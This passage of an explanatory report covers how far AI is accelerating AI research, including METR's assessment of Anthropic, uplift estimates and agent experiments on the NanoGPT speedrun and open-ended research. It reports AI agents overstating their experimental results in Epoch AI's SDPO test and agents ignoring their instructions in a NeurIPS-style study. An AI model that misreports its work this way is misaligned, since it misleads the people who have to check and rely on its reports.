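To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort. Let $p$ be the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability, and let $\lambda$ now apply to research effort as a whole, so that $r = \lambda p$. Subtracting $s$ from both sides of the condition and dividing by $1-s$ gives

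$$\frac{\lambda}{1-s} \times p \times c > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research, which equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort if progress has been steady. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, and they assume that research effort also triples, based on estimates for staff and chips. These figures give a return of about 1.

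To estimate $c$, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. Tripling training compute has added about 7 points to a model's score. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, $c$ is about 6.5. The value in the example, 0.8, is much smaller because it uses a different capability scale.

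The condition then requires $p$ to be greater than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Tripling efficiency, which is worth about 7 points, has required tripling research effort. For AI to provide the next tripling of effort without more people or chips, those 7 points must be enough to triple effort, at roughly 15% per point.

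To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift, meaning that they got four times as much done with AI as they would have without it. Spread over 16 points, that is

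$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or about 9% per point. This is below 15%, so they conclude that the acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining.

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. It relies on people's guesses about their own productivity, and Anthropic expects the true uplift to be lower. Labor is also only one input to research, so making researchers four times as productive would not quadruple research effort. If effort had only doubled, the figure would be about 4%. According to a post in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, an uplift above twofold is plausible given how much more code Anthropic's staff now produce. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16-point capability gain is measured up to Opus 4.8, so the uplift and the gain are for different models. However, 9% is an average over time, and a point gained in 2026 probably helped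 more than one gained in early 2025.

The 15% threshold is equally uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering the whole training process, in which efficiency improves tenfold each year. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, and the conclusion would reverse. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labor. The gap between 9% and 15% is too uncertain to be reassuring, and the calculation is useful mainly for showing what the companies would have to measure.

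### What could weaken the loop

The elasticities can fall when one input becomes scarce. If AI took over programming but not research taste, human labor would be a bottleneck. Full automation would remove that bottleneck but not the others, which are more physical.

Spending more on inference compute, the computing power that runs a trained model, doesn't always make automated researchers more productive. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The returns to human labor fell much more slowly. If other research tasks follow the same pattern, a company could run a million agents and get little more research than from a thousand.

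Training compute may limit how much a better algorithm can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that recent algorithms bring larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this limit with $C = \min(A,T)\times T$, where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $A$ and $T$ both start at 10, capability is 100, and raising $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing until $T$ rises. Pachocki, who expects automated research to succeed, observes that algorithmic progress tends to accompany access to compute. But researchers may have discovered methods suited to large runs because their computing power kept growing. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers could look for methods that work better in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

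Data is another possible limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and better problems to train on. Developers may benefit from better filtering only once. They can more easily keep creating practice problems and simulated environments, and AI can help. Silver and Sutton's approach would ease this limit where agents can readily collect useful experience, which is easier in programming than in medicine.

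Companies can also overcome some of these limits by spending money. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data to improve AI further. This economic loop strengthens the feedback, but it is slower than changing an algorithm because companies have to build the chips, data centers and power supply.

### Can more research labor replace experiment compute?

Compute for experiments is the most disputed bottleneck. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If a lab suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers, it would still have the same number of chips to test their ideas.

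The effect depends on how well labor can substitute for compute. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $R$ is research effort, $L$ is human and AI labor, $E$ is experiment compute and a higher $\rho$ means easier substitution. Start with both inputs at 1, then multiply labor by 100 while compute stays the same. With $\rho = 0.5$, research effort rises about thirtyfold. With $\rho = -1$, it roughly doubles, and no further amount of labor could push it above 2.

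Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took the more optimistic view in a 2025 report, arguing that AI could set off a "software intelligence explosion" without any increase in hardware. Once AI does all the research, a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, progress accelerates when the return to research, $\lambda/(1-s)$, exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues' rough value of 1 is on that boundary. This reasoning assumes that labor can make up for a shortage of experiments. Skilled AI researchers might do so by designing smaller trials, stopping hopeless runs early and finding bugs before a run begins.

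In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how well labor and compute substitute for each other in AI research, using data on staff, compute and their relative prices at leading AI companies. If useful experiments stay the same size, the two appear to substitute for each other fairly well. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labor and compute appear to be complements, and a shortage of compute would hold research back. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive, so the study doesn't justify confidence either that an explosion will happen or that limited compute will prevent one.

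OpenAI's own figures don't settle the question. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents grew, but the company's computing power had also increased significantly. In the search for new paradigms, the answer may depend on the idea, since some ideas show their value in small models and others only in very large ones.

### Narrow gains and broad gains

The model so far treats capability as one number, but AI may improve at some kinds of research much faster than others. Tasks with a quick automatic test, such as making a program run faster, are easier to train on and search. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's internal benchmark for self-improvement, which consists of tasks such as debugging research systems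 and improving training recipes. That gain doesn't show an equal improvement in recognizing important new ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven progress can produce a burst that then stalls. Suppose training has two necessary parts, and AI can improve only the second. If the computing costs of the parts add together, overall efficiency is

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

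With both parts at 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. Making the second part ten times as efficient raises the total to 0.91, and making it a thousand times as efficient raises it to 0.999. An AI that achieved that thousandfold gain on its own part would still not have doubled the efficiency of the whole system. A single part can also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

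The acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could get better at optimizing algorithms, and those algorithms could make it better still at optimization, while it improved only slowly at work that is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every ability. They suggest that AI researchers might make steady progress on benchmarks yet remain less effective at finding major breakthroughs, such as a method that lets models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. Automated research could then advance very quickly within the existing paradigm before reaching that paradigm's limits. However, an AI trying only to raise a benchmark score might still discover such a learning method, and the narrow gains would then spread to other abilities.

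## How much AI speeds up AI research now

How strongly AI feeds back into its own development depends partly on how much it already helps its developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that until late 2026, most public information about this came from the AI companies. Anthropic then invited the evaluator METR to examine its internal data, and METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

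### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR chose its own methods, reached its own conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

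Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

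The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. Combining many benchmarks into one index also requires an assumption about how hard the tasks are, which affects how much a gain on a hard test counts compared with a gain on an easy one. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

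When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller than it is. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the later rate look faster.

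Data on unreleased models make it more likely that the pace of AI progress has changed lastingly, rather than that Mythos Preview was a single jump. METR was able to include models that Anthropic used internally, dated by when most employees got access, and the estimate rose to 1.9 from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace.

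### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The people METR interviewed disagreed on the cause. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

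A change in training methods could also speed up progress without any automation of research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. These models had already appeared during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain why progress has since doubled. But developers may have kept improving how they train them, and some of that gain would have come without AI's help.

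If AI caused 80% of the doubling, its contribution is somewhat less than a factor of two. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put that contribution at about 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

An outsider can check very little of this reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It also says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so an expert who saw all of it might still disagree with METR's conclusions.

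The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can scrutinize the AECI estimate fairly well because METR published the results of the alternative analyses. The 80% figure is much harder to judge because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further, so readers largely have to trust METR's finding that there is no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

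### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labor by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates this multiplier in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. **From overall progress to better algorithms.** Models improve because companies use more training compute and because they find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. Suppose that compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Progress at double that rate would bring a gain of 81 times. Compute still supplies only a factor of 3, so algorithms must supply 27, which is three triplings in a year instead of one. Cotra's own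 estimate for this step is 2.5 to 3, which widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and about AI's share of it.
2. **From better algorithms to research labor.** Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important and combine as $R = L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$, where $R$ is research effort, $L$ is labor and $E$ is experiment compute. If AI doesn't increase $E$, then tripling $R$ takes nine times as much labor. A range of 2 to 3 for algorithms becomes a range of 4 to 9 for labor.
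3. **Allowance for harder ideas.** Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Human staff and compute are growing at about their old rates, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The first two steps magnify any error in the starting figure, as the range of METR's estimates shows. The table leaves out the third step and assumes, as in the example, that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

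| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labor uplift required |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The result is just as sensitive to the second step. With labor's exponent at one half, an algorithmic speedup of 2.5 requires a labor uplift of about 6. The required uplift would fall below 4 if labor mattered more and its exponent were 0.7, and rise to about 21 if labor mattered less and the exponent were 0.3.

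Even so, the arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of experiment compute will hold automated research back. If labor substituted so poorly for compute that extra labor could at most double research effort, AI could not have made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. So if the doubling is real and AI caused most of it, compute has been a weaker constraint at Anthropic than the most pessimistic models imply.

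Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to letting each researcher experience ten days for every day that passes outside, so that they read and think faster as well as program faster. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way. AI probably doesn't speed up all of these activities equally. If it speeds up programming far more than thinking, programming has to become much more than ten times faster to produce the same overall effect.

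### What Anthropic's staff report

In October, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it, because the 12 is an average from informal emoji polls on Slack. METR treated the average as very loose evidence.

The poll also measured something different from Cotra's uplift. In its May 2026 survey of AI use, METR tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value, because people with AI take on tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. Without AI, the researcher would have made only the two charts that mattered and spent the rest of the time on something else, so the gain in useful work is much smaller than the gain in speed.

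More formal surveys have also been unreliable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey results provided little information about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

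The reported gains were already large when the models were much weaker. In a forum thread about a system card, the document a company publishes about a new model, wunan and others discussed a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users in late 2025. Some thought these figures were too high, and one cited a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. But such estimates can also be too low, because a measure of speed can miss AI's help with more valuable work.

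Records of code output don't rely on people's memory, but they have other problems. The METR post by Kwa (2026) inferred an uplift above twofold, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, but AI often writes longer code than necessary. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

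### The public record of discoveries

If AI is speeding up research this much, some of the effect might be visible outside the companies. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used AI agents to collect and analyze public records of discoveries in three areas, looking for a change in pace, particularly around January 2026. The team warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in finding software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. People reported 6 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 in 2026 by August 5. The team confirmed that AI found at least 18 of the 39. At Microsoft, the annual rate rose to about 2.5 times that of 2025, but only 1.3% of the 2026 reports credit AI. This low share may reflect missing credits or a larger human effort to find flaws. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers have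 used grew much more slowly, though attacks often come months after discovery.

In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics papers in January and 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Progress on established lists of open problems is a better measure, and AI had helped solve three of those problems in 2026. Some of the work seems to have needed little expert direction. In an account METR quotes, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and let it make the mathematical choices. METR cautions that expertise can also enter through choosing the problem, training the model and checking its results.

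METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, the area closest to research on AI algorithms. It examined seven records, including the strength of a chess program, the speed of commercial planning software and the time needed to train small neural networks. The chess program, Stockfish, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in pace. A language model is credited in only one update, which made the program 0.6% faster. AI agents have set a record for training an image classifier and contributed to the NanoGPT training record, but the gains were not unusually large.

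METR considers four explanations for the differences among these areas:

- **Spending:** people may have spent much more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it for optimization.
- **Difficulty:** AI may be better suited to some kinds of discovery, or companies may have trained it more for them.
- **Disclosure:** AI companies may have found more efficient algorithms and kept them secret.
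- **Data quality:** it may be harder to notice an acceleration where the records are poor.

Companies may be keeping better training methods secret, which would reconcile the public record with the Anthropic assessment. They have an obvious reason to do so, and Anthropic gave that kind of reason for its redactions. Some evidence of internal gains is public. For example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made generating text more than 15% more efficient. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model, Fable 5, helps develop frontier language models, so outsiders may be working with weaker tools than the company's own staff.

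But secrecy could explain almost any lack of public progress, so that explanation needs independent support. METR's access to Anthropic provides some, though not for every kind of discovery. Anthropic's models may have improved because of better training data and practice problems, which wouldn't make a chess program stronger or shorten a fixed training task. The public record therefore doesn't refute the claim that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, but it is evidence against the idea that current AI speeds up every kind of algorithmic research as soon as people can use it.

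### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Whether progress has doubled also matters under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's models would reach the policy's threshold for automated research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or could cause a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

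For acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that AI's part in the research is a substantial cause of the speedup, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

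By "twice the rate", Anthropic means two years of normal progress in one year, as in the example of 81 times instead of 9. It adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling one input need not double progress. So an engineer's report of a twofold or even fourfold uplift doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold.

In August, Anthropic's public position was that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The version of the risk report that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one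 of the report's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic then said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Based on the policy and METR's assessment, Cotra thinks it already has.

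Part of this disagreement is about the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an average that includes Anthropic's slow period. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, which would make the acceleration look smaller. But AI may already have been helping with research toward the end of METR's baseline period, and removing that help from the baseline would make the acceleration look larger.

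The condition about cause is easier to meet than the doubling, because AI need only be a plausible and substantial cause, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's figures are too imprecise to distinguish a factor of 1.9 from a doubling, so a company that waits for clear proof could pass the threshold long before it says so. Crossing the threshold matters because Anthropic's plans for that level include complete logs of its critical AI development work and outside review of its risk reports.

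### Whether the acceleration now sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 9% per ECI point, against a threshold of about 15%, came from a fourfold uplift over 16 points. With Cotra's tenfold uplift, the same calculation gives

$$10^{1/16} \approx 1.155$$

or 15.5% per point, which is just above the threshold.

This overstates the change. Anthropic's best internal model in October was more capable than Opus 4.8, where the 16-point range ends, so the uplift reflects a gain of more than 16 points. If the gain was 20 points, the uplift comes to 12% per point. More importantly, the threshold applies to total research effort, not just labor. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times the labor raises research effort by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Over 16 points that is 7.5% per point, compared with about 4% for a fourfold increase in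 labor.

The November findings therefore bring the estimate closer to the 15% threshold but don't show that AI has reached it. The threshold is also uncertain. Under the faster rate of algorithmic progress, it falls to about 7%, and an estimate of 7.5% would be just enough. Since the tenfold uplift is also an inference from METR's estimate, the calculation can't settle whether AI has reached the threshold.

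METR's measurements don't directly show whether progress would keep accelerating without more compute, either. Progress that doubles in speed and then stays at the new speed has accelerated only once. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic was still adding staff and chips.

Forecasters have nevertheless changed their views considerably. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This means a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance before 2029. These forecasts depend on the acceleration compounding, and there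 is much less evidence for that than for the acceleration itself.

### Scores and paradigm shifts

People at Anthropic still set the research agenda, so the speedup there is mostly evidence about human-AI research. Researchers now try more ideas, but they still choose which ones to try. METR found mainly that AI helped people do research, though it also found early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Weston and Foerster could reasonably count the speedup at Anthropic as a success for joint research, even though Anthropic didn't build its models specifically for collaboration.

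METR's method compares Anthropic with its own past, when its researchers had weaker AI. That can't show whether Anthropic would now move faster without its researchers or with AI trained to work alongside them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Publishing these figures regularly would show how quickly the human share of research is shrinking, but comparing autonomous research with human-AI research would still require similar projects that differ in how much people take part.

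The index also can't distinguish a new paradigm from faster refinement of an old one, because both raise the scores in the same way. The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models came after people found a new paradigm. The faster rise at Anthropic since October 2025 could come from another new method or from many more small improvements to existing ones.

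## Whether AI agents find new paradigms or refine old ones

A capability score can rise because of one new method or many adjustments to an old one. To tell which, someone has to examine the individual ideas, and AI companies keep most of theirs secret. The ideas are public in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model with 124 million parameters as quickly as possible on eight chips. Training ends when the model predicts unseen text to a fixed standard, and every record comes with its code and a description of the change.

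### The ideas behind 77 records

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records that together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, graded each record on its origin and on its depth, meaning how non-obvious the idea was.

| Scale | Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shallow | Routine use of a library, or tuning a setting | Upgrading the PyTorch software |
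| Depth | Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the amount of text per training step in three phases |
| Depth | Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field | Giving the model extra information about pairs of neighboring words or word parts |
| Depth | Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |
| Origin | Imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | The FlashAttention 3 library |
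| Origin | Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | A pattern of connections from image networks, applied to a transformer |
| Origin | Invented | The core idea began in the speedrun | Muon |

Shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Speedups multiply, so if one entry doubles the speed and the next triples it, training becomes six times faster. If METR combined the depth grades this way, the deeper ideas made training only about 1.5 times faster, since $21 \times 1.5 \approx 31$. METR's figures for the origin of ideas do multiply to roughly the total: imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times.

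A shallow idea can produce a large gain. One contributor gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released library. But such opportunities became rarer. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were largely catching up with published research, but about a third of the later records were inventions.

Muon shows what a deep idea looks like in this contest. An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change a model's parameters at each step of training. The parameters sit in large grids, and the proposed change to a grid is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so the weak directions also affect what the model learns. It puts each strength $\sigma$, on a scale from 0 to 1, through this formula several times:

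$$\sigma \mapsto 3.4445\,\sigma - 4.7750\,\sigma^3 + 2.0315\,\sigma^5$$

Muon raises a direction with a strength of 0.01 to 0.03, then 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09, while strong directions stay between about 0.7 and 1.2. Nobody could have arrived at this method by tuning the usual optimizer, which scales each parameter separately. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon therefore passes both parts of the test for a paradigm shift, although it replaces only one component of training.

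Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 are credited to an AI agent and a person together. One agent merged two steps of a calculation, and another improved how a program reads memory. METR graded all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. One agent also found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

METR warns that four cases prove little and that recent human records are similar. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records picked at random would include none about 20% of the time, since $(2/3)^4 \approx 0.20$. METR also doesn't know how much people directed the agents, how much compute the agents used or how often they failed. The top grade also requires wide adoption, which takes time, and the agents' work has had less of it because they arrived late.

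### Agents in the speedrun

Controlled runs avoid some of these problems, because the experimenters can see the failures as well as the successes. The AI company Prime Intellect has done two sets of runs in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants can change the optimizer, the starting values and some other settings, but not the rest of the model. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first set, in which agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930.

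The agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they concentrated on other people's entries. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company therefore cut off internet access. It ran 18 models a total of 153 times. Each agent started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. The best human entry by then needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed

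$$\frac{3290-2726}{3290-2600} = 81.7\%$$

of the gap. The table shows the best run for some of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days to final result | Gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
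| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to ones in the literature. The stronger models did better because they ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped a family of ideas after one bad trial, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated borderline trials and retried ideas that had failed earlier, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made training worse individually but improved it together.

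These are real research skills, and they belong to the fourth step of the research loop, judging results. Some models also formed and tested theories. Kimi K3 built a small simulation to find better numbers for Muon's formula. The new numbers looked better in theory but performed worse in training, so the model revised its explanation. This is good science, but it refines a method that a person invented.

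*NanoGPT-Bench*, which the AI company Intology published in May 2026, reports a much lower figure, with coding agents recovering only 9.3% of human progress. The agents spent most of their compute on tuning settings and rarely attempted algorithmic research. Some often reasoned about changes to the algorithm but avoided making them.

The two percentages don't measure the same thing, because the experiments used different agents and rules, and Prime Intellect's figure is for the best run of its best model. GPT-5.5 closed only 8.1% of the gap in Prime Intellect's experiment, so much of the difference could come from the choice of model. Intology also has an interest in showing that ordinary coding agents fall short, because it builds its own research agents, one of which set a speedrun record. Still, both companies found that agents mostly refined known methods, in a contest where Muon had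 shown that a deeper idea was possible.

### Rediscovering a human method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly, in an experiment described by Owen and Lynette Bye. Agents had to invent a technique for the later stage of training, and the researchers compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which was published too recently to be in the models' training data. In SDPO, a model attempts a problem and receives feedback on its mistakes. Given this feedback, the same model predicts how the answer should have gone, and training moves its unaided answers toward those predictions. SDPO belongs to the self-distillation research that Chen, Wang and Qu count as a recent "paradigm arrival".

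GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models overstated their results, so people had to check everything.

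Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results no longer tested invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the original paper's results, even when they had its ideas. Better ideas alone would not have been enough for these agents, because they also had trouble making a known idea work.

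The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because Epoch picked a human method that had succeeded, and people have tried and dropped many others. A typical human team with 3,000 hours of chip time might also have fallen far short of SDPO. A fair comparison would need results from people who started with the same question and budget.

An earlier test found that an agent's average and best results can differ greatly. *ResearchGym* (2026) took the data and tests from five published papers, withheld each paper's new method and asked an agent using GPT-5 to beat the older methods. It succeeded in only 1 of 15 evaluations. In one run, though, it beat the solution from a paper that a leading machine learning conference had highlighted.

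Rare successes matter more for agents than for people, because companies can run agents many times. If every attempt had an independent 1-in-15 chance, 45 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. But a success is useful only if someone can pick it out. This is easy if an automatic score identifies it, but when the results are papers about an open question, someone may have to read all 45.

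### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and their colleagues gave an AI agent two open questions, each the central question of an unpublished paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running the model and more for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed its papers as they would conference submissions.

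They rejected both. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired the rented machines when these failed. Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons for the poor results:

1. The agents had poor judgment about what a good paper needs. They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and treated the results as conclusive.
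2. They responded uncreatively to flaws in their research. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems as the human experts did, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the study.
3. They didn't backtrack effectively. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried another, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
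4. They were poorly aware of their resources. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one stopped seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
5. They lost track of their instructions, including a minimum time for exploring ideas and a limit on the paper's length.

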